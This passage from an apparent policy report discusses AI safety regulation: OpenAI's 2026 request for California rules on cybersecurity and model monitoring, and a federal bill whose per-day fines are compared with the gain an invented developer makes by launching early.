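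Minimum requirements for all developers would reduce the advantage a company gains by promising little. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, who warned that the cost of complying could create a "moat" protecting established companies if the rules applied to smaller ones, but added that the protections might still be necessary.

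A federal bill from July 2026 would go further by having licensed outside verifiers assess whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If the developer in the invented case launched six weeks before its safeguards were ready, it could be fined up to $42 million for one continuing violation, far less than the $300 million it would lose by waiting.
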